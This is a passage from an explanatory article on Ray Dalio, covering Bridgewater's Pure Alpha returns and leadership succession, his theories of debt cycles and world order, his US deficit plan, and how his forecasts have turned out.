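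The two sides are closer on the investing than they sound. If 98 of every 100 trades follow the rules but the other two are Dalio's own and each 50 times as large, his trades account for just over half of the money. The rules were largely his as well. In 2001 he had his team program a "depression gauge" based on his theory into the system, and on September 30, 2008, it switched the firm's strategy. The remaining dispute is about how often he overrode the rules and with how much money, and only the trading records could settle it.

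The "coin flip" study, if it existed, covered Dalio's personal ideas rather than Bridgewater's whole system, so it would not show that Pure Alpha had no edge. Bridgewater (2022) reported that the whole system succeeded in 58 percent of the markets it traded over two years, in line with its long-term average.

Earlier critics had gone too far. Harry Markopolos, who had exposed Bernie Madoff's fraud, told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Bridgewater was a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. Copeland says it was not, and reports that SEC staff were satisfied that the firm did invest its clients' money. In October 2017 the financial writer James Grant raised doubts about the firm's auditor and about former Bridgewater employees at its outside bank. According to Institutional Investor, he admitted on CNBC a week later that he had been wrong about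 both, but still maintained that people would come to associate the next financial crisis with a distracted Dalio.

### Pure Alpha after 2011

Most press reports give the return of Pure Alpha II, the riskier version, also called Pure Alpha 18 percent after its target volatility.

| Period | Version | Return | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2019 | Pure Alpha II | about 4% a year | probably after |
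| 2020 | Pure Alpha I | −7.6% | probably after |
| 2020 | Pure Alpha II | −12.6% | probably after |
| 2021 | Pure Alpha II | about 8% | probably after |
| First half of 2022 | Pure Alpha II | 32.2% | after |
| 2025 | Pure Alpha II | 33–34% | not stated |
| January–September 2026 | Not stated | 18.4% | not stated |

The figure for 2012 to 2019 comes from Bloomberg (2020) and is probably after fees. The same report gives an average of 11.5 percent a year since 1991, which matches the average in Institutional Investor (2020), where the fund's winning years are counted after fees. In those eight years Pure Alpha had one very good year, 2018, when it gained 14.6 percent while most markets fell. In the first half of 2016 it lost 12 percent, its worst first half in more than 20 years (Wieczner, 2016). In 2019 Pure Alpha II lost 0.5 percent, its first annual loss since 2000.

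Because many clients use Pure Alpha as an overlay, it is fairer to compare it with other macro funds, which also bet on whole economies, than with American stocks, which returned 31.5 percent in 2019. Bloomberg's index of macro funds rose 6.4 percent that year, and rivals such as Brevan Howard had record gains in 2020, when Bridgewater misread the pandemic. Pure Alpha II was down 18.6 percent by August 2020, according to Burton's *The losses continue to pile up for hedge fund king Ray Dalio* (2020). It recovered some of this by December and ended the year with the loss shown in the table. Institutional Investor's *After a Lackluster Year Bridgewater Regains Some Ground* (2021) gives that loss for both versions of the fund. Several institutions withdrew their money, according to Bloomberg's *Bridgewater's Flagship Hedge Fund Gains 32% for First Half of Year* (2022).

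These returns would have turned $100 at the start of 2012 into about $129 at the end of 2021, or 2.6 percent a year, compared with an average of about 14.6 percent over the previous 20 years. Some of the drop came from lower interest on cash, which paid roughly 3 percent a year in the earlier period and almost nothing in the later one. That leaves a shortfall of about nine points. At a volatility of 18 percent, bad luck alone would produce a shortfall that large in about one decade out of 20, so Pure Alpha had probably lost some of its edge. Copeland's explanation, which fits the timing, is that cheap computing let rivals copy and then improve on rules like Dalio's.

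Pure Alpha II then had its best half-year in a long time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and the fund gained 32.2 percent after fees through June, Mandl (2022) reported in *Bridgewater's flagship fund posts gains of 32% through June*. It lost 8 percent in July but was up 34.6 percent for the year by September 30, the day Dalio gave up control of Bridgewater. Much of that gain was gone by December, and the fund lost money in 2023 before rising again in 2024.

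### Twelve years of succession

Dalio began planning his succession in 2010 and thought it might take only two years. "We didn't have a board," he told Schatzker, adding that the firm had no idea how to establish good governance. Over the following decade seven people served as chief executive or co-chief executive, including Dalio, who stepped down as co-chief executive in 2017. He stayed on as one of three co-chief investment officers and kept control of the firm. Dalio had designed Bridgewater's system to let the best ideas win, but Jensen said the succession was difficult because Dalio "had strong views on how things should go".

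In January 2022 the firm named two co-chief executives: Bar Dea, a former major in the Israeli army who had joined in 2015, and Mark Bertolini, who had run the health insurer Aetna. On September 30, 2022, Dalio transferred all his voting rights to the board and stepped down as co-chief investment officer. Confino (2022) reports in *Bridgewater continues long legacy of shared leadership roles* that Dalio kept a minority stake, a board seat and the title of mentor, and hoped to stay in those roles until he died.

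Dalio stayed less than three years. A letter to investors dated July 21, 2025, which Hedgeweek (2025) quotes, announced that Bridgewater had bought back the last of his shares. He also left the board, and Bloomberg Law's *Bridgewater Founder Dalio Sells His Remaining Stake in Firm* (2025) reported both steps on July 31. Brunei's sovereign wealth fund withdrew money from a Bridgewater fund to buy nearly 20 percent of the firm. Prince became the largest individual partner.

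### Bridgewater under Nir Bar Dea

Bar Dea, who later became sole chief executive, cut jobs and spent more on artificial intelligence. He also limited new investment in Pure Alpha and returned some of the fund's money to clients, betting that a smaller fund would earn more. Bridgewater's total assets fell from about $150 billion in 2022 to $92 billion in July 2025, then recovered to $102 billion by mid-2026.

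Pure Alpha gained 33 percent in 2025 according to Sen (2025), or 34 percent according to Sen's later article, *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* (2026). The firm made its highest profits ever that year. The fund gained another 18.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026).

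Even so, two of the firm's seven institutional owners, the Koch family and the Canadian pension fund Omers, sold their entire stakes at a loss at the end of 2025, according to 中财网's *股东亏本也要退出，“全球最大对冲基金”怎么了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Dalio had also sold his last shares at a discount.

Fees explain much of the apparent contradiction. At the standard 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits, a firm earns $2.8 billion in fees from a $100 billion fund that returns 4 percent. If the fund shrinks to $70 billion, it has to return 10 percent to generate the same fees, and half of them then depend on profits that may not come next year. The firm's owners may therefore prefer a larger fund with steady fees, even though clients gain from a smaller one with better returns.

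Selling below the purchase price does not necessarily mean an overall loss either. The Teacher Retirement System of Texas, which also wants to sell, bought 2.4 percent of Bridgewater from Dalio for $250 million in 2012. It valued the stake at $384 million five years later and at $279 million at the end of 2025, but it had also collected about $250 million from its share of the fees. Not all owners wanted to sell, and only four accepted when Bridgewater offered to buy shares from current and former employees.

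The recovery is weak evidence that Dalio had been holding the firm back. The fund was smaller, and markets were unusually good for traders like Bridgewater, who profited from the swings caused by President Trump's tariffs. A Goldman Sachs executive whom Sen quotes called 2025 the best year for hedge funds since 2009. Jensen and Prince, who had worked with Dalio for decades, were still choosing the investments, and Jensen's work on artificial intelligence had begun in 2018. It is also hard to judge a fund this volatile by one excellent year, since it had gained nearly as much in six months under Dalio.

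The size of the fund is a more serious mark against him. By the end of 2005, Dalio thought the firm was near the limit of what it could invest well. Yet Pure Alpha grew from $38.6 billion in early 2009 to $82.3 billion at the end of 2015. He controlled the firm during those years, and a larger fund meant larger fees. If shrinking the fund did help, he could have shrunk it years earlier.

In November 2026 Karen Karniol-Tambour, co-chief investment officer with Jensen and Prince, agreed to leave Bridgewater after 20 years to become the first chief executive of Canada's new state investment fund, Stenlund (2026) reported in *Hedgefondtopp lämnar efter 20 år*.

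## Books on debt and world order, and Dalio's role as a commentator

### From the D-process to the big debt cycle

Dalio's books on debt grew out of the financial crisis of 2008. John Cassidy wrote in The New Yorker that in 2007 Dalio predicted that the boom in housing and lending would end badly. Later that year, Dalio warned the Bush administration that many of the world's largest banks were close to insolvency. Pure Alpha's gain in 2008 came partly from bonds and gold, according to The Hedge Fund Journal.

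In March 2009 he told O'Keefe that most people wrongly think of a depression as a very bad recession. A recession, in his account, starts when the central bank raises interest rates, usually to control inflation, and ends when it lowers them. He called a depression a "D-process" because he found the word "depression" too frightening. It happens when debts are too large to sustain and interest rates are already near zero, so the central bank cannot revive the economy by cutting rates. Lenders then write off part of what they are owed, which risks falling prices, or the central bank prints money, which risks inflation, or both happen.

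The D-process resembles the "failure" that Dalio had described to Congress in 1982, but by 2009 he had more historical evidence for it. He kept a binder with detailed timelines of four cases: Germany in the 1920s, the Great Depression, Latin America in the 1980s and Japan in the 1990s. He thought the new crisis was most like the Depression, because it was global.

*Principles for Navigating Big Debt Crises* (2018) extended the comparison to the 48 biggest debt crises of the previous hundred years. *How Countries Go Broke* (2025) draws on 35 cases and concentrates on the last part of the process, when the government and then the central bank get into trouble.

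The cycle starts when people borrow to spend more. One person's spending is another's income, so incomes and asset prices rise and lenders lend more. Repaying the debt has the opposite effect. These short cycles last about six years on average, and over time they add up to a "big debt cycle" of about 80 years, give or take 25. By the end, borrowers can't afford the interest rates that lenders require. If lenders start to sell their bonds, the central bank must either let interest rates rise or create money to buy the bonds. Dalio finds that central banks always end up creating money, so lenders are repaid in money that buys less. A government that has borrowed in a foreign currency cannot print the money to repay it, so its crisis is worse.

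He thinks a country can limit the damage through what he calls a "beautiful deleveraging". It combines measures that lower prices, such as spending cuts and debt write-offs, with enough new money to offset their effect on prices.

### The arithmetic of the US deficit

Dalio's advice for the United States rests on simple arithmetic. If debt and the deficit are both percentages of this year's GDP, and the deficit includes interest, then:

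next year's debt ratio = (debt + deficit) / (1 + growth)

Growth here is nominal, so it includes inflation. With debt at 100 percent of GDP and growth of 4 percent, a deficit of 6 percent raises debt to 106/1.04, or 101.9 percent of GDP. A deficit of 3 percent lowers it to 103/1.04, or 99 percent. The table continues the calculation.

| Debt as % of GDP | 6% deficit | 4% deficit | 3% deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
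| Now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 101.9 | 100 | 99.0 |
| After 10 years | 116 | 100 | 92 |
| After 20 years | 127 | 100 | 86 |
| Eventually | 150 | 100 | 75 |

The inputs are close to the real ones. *How Countries Go Broke* uses Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projections, with debt at 100 percent of GDP, growth of 3.9 percent and a deficit of about 6 percent. The CBO expected debt to reach 118 percent of GDP in 2035. Figures of around 120 percent for today's debt include what the government owes to its own funds. Dalio estimates that his plan would leave the debt burden 17 percent lower after ten years, and 31 percent lower after 20, than it would otherwise be. The table gives 21 and 32 percent.

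A deficit of 4 percent would stop the ratio from rising, but Dalio wants 3 percent, which would slowly lower it. He calls his plan the "3% 3-part solution" and also set it out in Time. Over three years, Congress would cut spending by 4 percent and raise tax revenue by 4 percent, and real interest rates would fall by one percentage point. He offers the plan as a fallback that would take effect automatically if politicians could not agree on anything better.

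The three parts add up to about 2.5 percent of GDP, not quite 3. According to the book's tables, the spending cut is worth about 0.8 percent of GDP and the tax increase 0.7 percent. Lowering the interest rate by one percentage point on a debt the size of GDP saves another 1 percent, though only gradually, as old bonds mature. The rest would have to come from effects such as paying interest on a smaller debt. If the Federal Reserve does not help, Dalio proposes cutting spending and raising taxes by 6 percent each, which he estimates would yield about 3 percent of GDP. According to his tables, the result would be 2.2 percent, enough to stabilize the debt but hardly enough to reduce it.

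He also calls interest rates the most powerful lever, because a cut of one percentage point has about four times the effect over 20 years of a 1 percent increase in tax revenue. Most of that difference comes from the units, because one point of interest is worth 1 percent of GDP, while 1 percent of tax revenue is worth only 0.17 percent.

To support his claim that the plan would be bearable, Dalio lists 40 large deficit cuts since 1960, classing 21 as painless and 19 as painful. The domestic or world economy was strong during 17 of the painless cuts and none of the painful ones. In the most successful American case, from 1993 to 1998, a deficit of 4 percent of GDP became a surplus of 1 percent. The list supports his advice to cut deficits in good times, although strong growth also helps make a cut look painless afterwards.

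The riskiest part of Dalio's budget plan is its reliance on the Fed to lower interest rates, which gives politicians another reason to pressure the Fed. Dalio names two signs that money is in great danger: the central bank buying bonds again to force down real interest rates, and the government gaining control of the central bank. He would answer that a credible deficit cut lowers rates anyway, because investors become more willing to hold government bonds.

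The target has since become harder to reach. The CBO figures assumed that the 2017 tax cuts would expire, and Dalio calculated that extending them would add 1.5 percent of GDP to the deficit. Congress extended most of them in July 2025. That December, Dalio told the Oxford Union that he did not expect the two parties to agree on a lasting fix, Fortune (2025) reported. Support for a 3 percent target then grew among House members of both parties, according to Tully (2026). *Statement for the Record* (Dalio, 2026), submitted to the House Budget Committee in March, endorsed the target. In it, Dalio said that every political leader he had spoken to agreed with the target in private but feared how voters would react to higher taxes or lower benefits. Putting the target into law would not remove that fear, since politicians would still have to choose which taxes to raise and what to cut.

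### The Big Cycle

*Principles for Dealing with the Changing World Order* (2021) treats debt as part of a larger theory. Dalio uses "order" to mean a monetary system, a country's system of government, or the relations between countries. He argues that orders rise and break down together in a "Big Cycle" driven by five forces: debt and money, conflict within countries, conflict between countries, acts of nature such as droughts and pandemics, and new technology.

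Dalio measures a country's power by its education, innovation, competitiveness, military strength, share of world trade, economic output, importance as a financial center, and reserve currency, which is a currency that other countries save and trade in. Education tends to improve first, and reserve currency status comes last. A country whose currency everyone wants can borrow cheaply, and it eventually borrows too much. The currency often keeps its reserve status after the country's other strengths have faded. Dalio sees this pattern in the Netherlands with the guilder, Britain with the pound, and now the United States. By his measures, China has been catching up for decades.

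The cycle has six stages.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The winners of a war or revolution create a new order and consolidate power |
| 2 | They build the institutions to run it |
| 3 | Peace and prosperity |
| 4 | Too much spending and debt, and growing gaps in wealth |
| 5 | Bad finances and intense conflict |
| 6 | Breakdown through civil war, revolution or war between countries |

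In *I've studied 500 years of history*, Dalio (2026) places the world in Stage 5. The signs he lists include fast-growing government debts, a movement out of paper currencies into gold, and gaps in wealth and values that feed populism. He dates the last Stage 6 to 1929–1945.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Dalio's theory of debt cycles has the most evidence behind it, since it draws on dozens of cases and describes a clear mechanism. His theory of world orders rests on far fewer cases. The reserve currency has changed only twice in his sequence, from the guilder to the pound and then to the dollar, which is too few times to establish an average length or a typical order of events. Adding more countries helps less than it seems to, because the Second World War ended many of their cycles at once, so they are not independent cases.

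Dalio writes that only about 20 percent of the roughly 750 currencies and debt markets that have existed since 1700 remain. This striking statistic is weaker than it looks because a currency can disappear without collapsing. The German mark and the French franc, for example, disappeared because their countries adopted the euro.

Reviewers of the 2025 book raised related doubts about its research. The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff praised Dalio's criticism of American and Japanese budgets and his use of centuries of data to study rare events, but objected that Dalio had not engaged with earlier work, including *This Time Is Different* (2009), the history of financial crises that Rogoff wrote with Carmen Reinhart. The objection is fair, because Dalio writes of the long debt cycle that "nobody acknowledges it or talks about it". Keith Wade, reviewing the book for the Society of Professional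 Economists, called it timely but criticized the lack of citations for the data. Without them, other researchers cannot easily check how Dalio chose and dated his cases. Richard Morrison, in The Daily Economy, admired the historical analysis but found the book too long and in places contradictory.

Dalio's average cycle length allows a wide range of end dates. A cycle that began in 1945 and lasts 80 years, give or take 25, can end at any time between 2000 and 2050. In his 2026 essay he gives the length as 75 years, give or take 30, which moves the earliest date back to 1990. His estimate that the present cycle was 90 to 95 percent complete in early 2025 is more precise. It implies an end between about 2029 and 2034, which makes it a better test of the theory than the averages.

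His method also makes the theory hard to refute. Dalio holds that a model should explain every big development in all countries and periods, and that if it doesn't, "an important influence is missing and needs to be added". This is a sensible way to improve a trading system, because new prices test the system every day. In a theory of history, it means that a case the model can't explain becomes a reason to add another force and never counts as evidence against the model. With five forces and flexible dates, the model can be made to fit almost any past.

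Some cases seem hard to square with Dalio's theory. After the Napoleonic Wars, the British government owed close to twice the country's annual output, yet Britain went on to a century of dominance. Japan's government debt has been more than double its GDP for years without a default. Dalio can answer that Japan's central bank bought much of the debt, which his theory counts as one of the ways out of heavy debt, but then the theory is compatible with both a collapse and decades of stagnation.

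Historians have made similar forecasts that turned out to be wrong. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), Paul Kennedy argued that great powers decline when their military commitments outgrow their economies, and he thought the United States was at risk. Four years later the Soviet Union broke up, and the United States was more dominant than before.

In reply to some of these criticisms, Dalio says that the cycle's length was never fixed, because it depends on conditions he can monitor, such as debt payments relative to income. He concedes that many warnings of debt crises have come to nothing. His main argument is that he has made a lot of money by betting on these relationships. That record is good evidence for his rules about interest rates and currencies, which he has tested in thousands of trades, but little evidence for an 80-year cycle, since his career covers only part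 of one.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Dated forecasts are a fairer test, and the table lists some of the clearest he has made since 2007. He made the 2020 remark on CNBC, published the 2022 estimate on LinkedIn, and included the 2025 forecasts in *How Countries Go Broke*.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The housing and lending boom will end badly | Right |
| March 2009 | Stocks will very likely get "materially cheaper" | Wrong: they had just hit bottom |
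| January 2020 | "Cash is trash" | Stocks fell by a third by late March, but ended the year 16% up |
| September 2022 | Interest rates of about 4.5% would lower stock prices by about 20% | Rates went higher. Stocks fell less than 10%, and were about a fifth higher by the end of 2023 |
| March 2025 | US stock prices more than reflect the country's strengths | Stocks were about 30% higher in November 2026 |
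| March 2025 | No military war between the US and China in the foreseeable future | Right so far |
| March 2025 | Significant risk of a debt squeeze and a downturn together in two or three years | Open until 2028 |
| March 2025 | 65% chance of a major debt restructuring or money printing within five years, if governments do not control their debts | Open until 2030 |

These forecasts are too few to give a success rate, but Dalio made the same mistake in 1971, 1982 and 2009, when he underestimated how much easier money would lift stocks. He was right about the danger in 2007 and has been too gloomy about stocks several times since. In 2009 he diagnosed the problem correctly, and his own theory named money printing as one of the ways out. The Fed announced a large expansion of its bond purchases on March 18, the day before the interview appeared.

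The last forecast will be hard to score. It implies a chance of nearly one in five each year, yet Dalio's gauge of short-term risk for the US government stood at zero when he wrote. He adds that the gauge can change overnight. "Monetization", his word for the printing, could also describe the Fed's bond purchases in 2009 and 2020. If the Fed buys bonds on that scale again in the next recession, Dalio could claim to have been right even if most people would not say the US had gone broke.

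Dalio acknowledges that his single forecasts are unreliable. In the 2025 book he writes that he is wrong at least a third of the time, and he told O'Keefe that with many long-term bets "my track record would be much worse". At Bridgewater he could limit the damage from a mistake by spreading his money over dozens of positions and changing his mind the next day, but someone who sells all their stocks after reading one of his warnings has neither protection.

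### Dalio in late 2026

Dalio now calls himself "founder and mentor" of the Dalio Family Office, which manages his family's investments and philanthropy from the United States, Abu Dhabi and Singapore. He also writes essays and gives frequent interviews. In *why I recommend being a catalytic leader* (2026), Dalio writes that the world is probably at the start of a very difficult period. In the same month, he compared government debt to plaque in the arteries and warned of an economic "heart attack", according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Like Plaque'* (2026).

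Pringle (2026), in *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*, reports that Dalio expects artificial intelligence to be one of the greatest boosts to productivity ever, a bubble with "devastating effects on many people", and a cause of much wider gaps in wealth. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in July, he explained how such a bubble bursts. A company can raise $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which makes its owners rich on paper, but they have to sell shares to get cash when taxes or interest payments fall due. In February 2024 he had judged that the largest technology stocks were not in a bubble, though not cheap either. The two judgements are compatible because prices rose a great deal in between, and anyone who sold in 2024 would have missed the rise. An economist at Citi quoted by Pringle doubts the comparison with earlier bubbles, because profit margins are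 close to record highs. In his 2025 book, Dalio estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the new technologies will help the economy 50% more than those of the past 30 years did, but that even this will not outweigh debt, conflict, climate change and aging populations.

Dalio advises investors to own gold. Pringle (2025), in *Ray Dalio says investors should take heed of the 1970s*, reported that he recommended about 15 percent of a portfolio. He said 5 to 15 percent on the podcast and 10 to 15 percent in November 2026, according to Hoffman (2026), in *There's still no substitute for 10-15% gold allocation in investor portfolios*. He reasons from the debt cycle that governments can repay bonds with devalued money, while gold depends on nobody's promise and central banks already hold it. He prefers gold to Bitcoin, which makes up about 1 percent of his own portfolio,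 because governments can monitor and seize Bitcoin more easily and he does not expect central banks to hold it in the same way.

Gold was worth about $4,000 an ounce when Dalio gave the advice in October 2025. It rose to a record in January 2026 and then fell, and the Chinese news site ifeng gave a price of $3,573 on November 26, about 36 percent below the year's high. An investor who had put 15 percent of a portfolio into gold in October 2025 would have lost less than 2 percent of the whole portfolio, so the advice has been cheap to follow despite the poor timing. Dalio also tells investors to keep the share constant, which would have meant selling some gold near the top. Liverance (2026) calculates in *Ray Dalio Keeps Telling Investors to Hold Gold* that a retiree with $800,000 who follows the rule also gives up about $430 a month in interest on US government debt.

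Public filings give only a partial view of how Dalio invests his own money. Bloomberg's *Ray Dalio's Family Office Reveals $500 Million Bet on US Stocks* (2026) reported that his family office had about $503 million in the US stock market at the end of 2025, more than three-quarters of it in one exchange-traded fund. These filings cover securities listed in the United States but leave out gold bars and futures, so they cannot show how much gold he owns.
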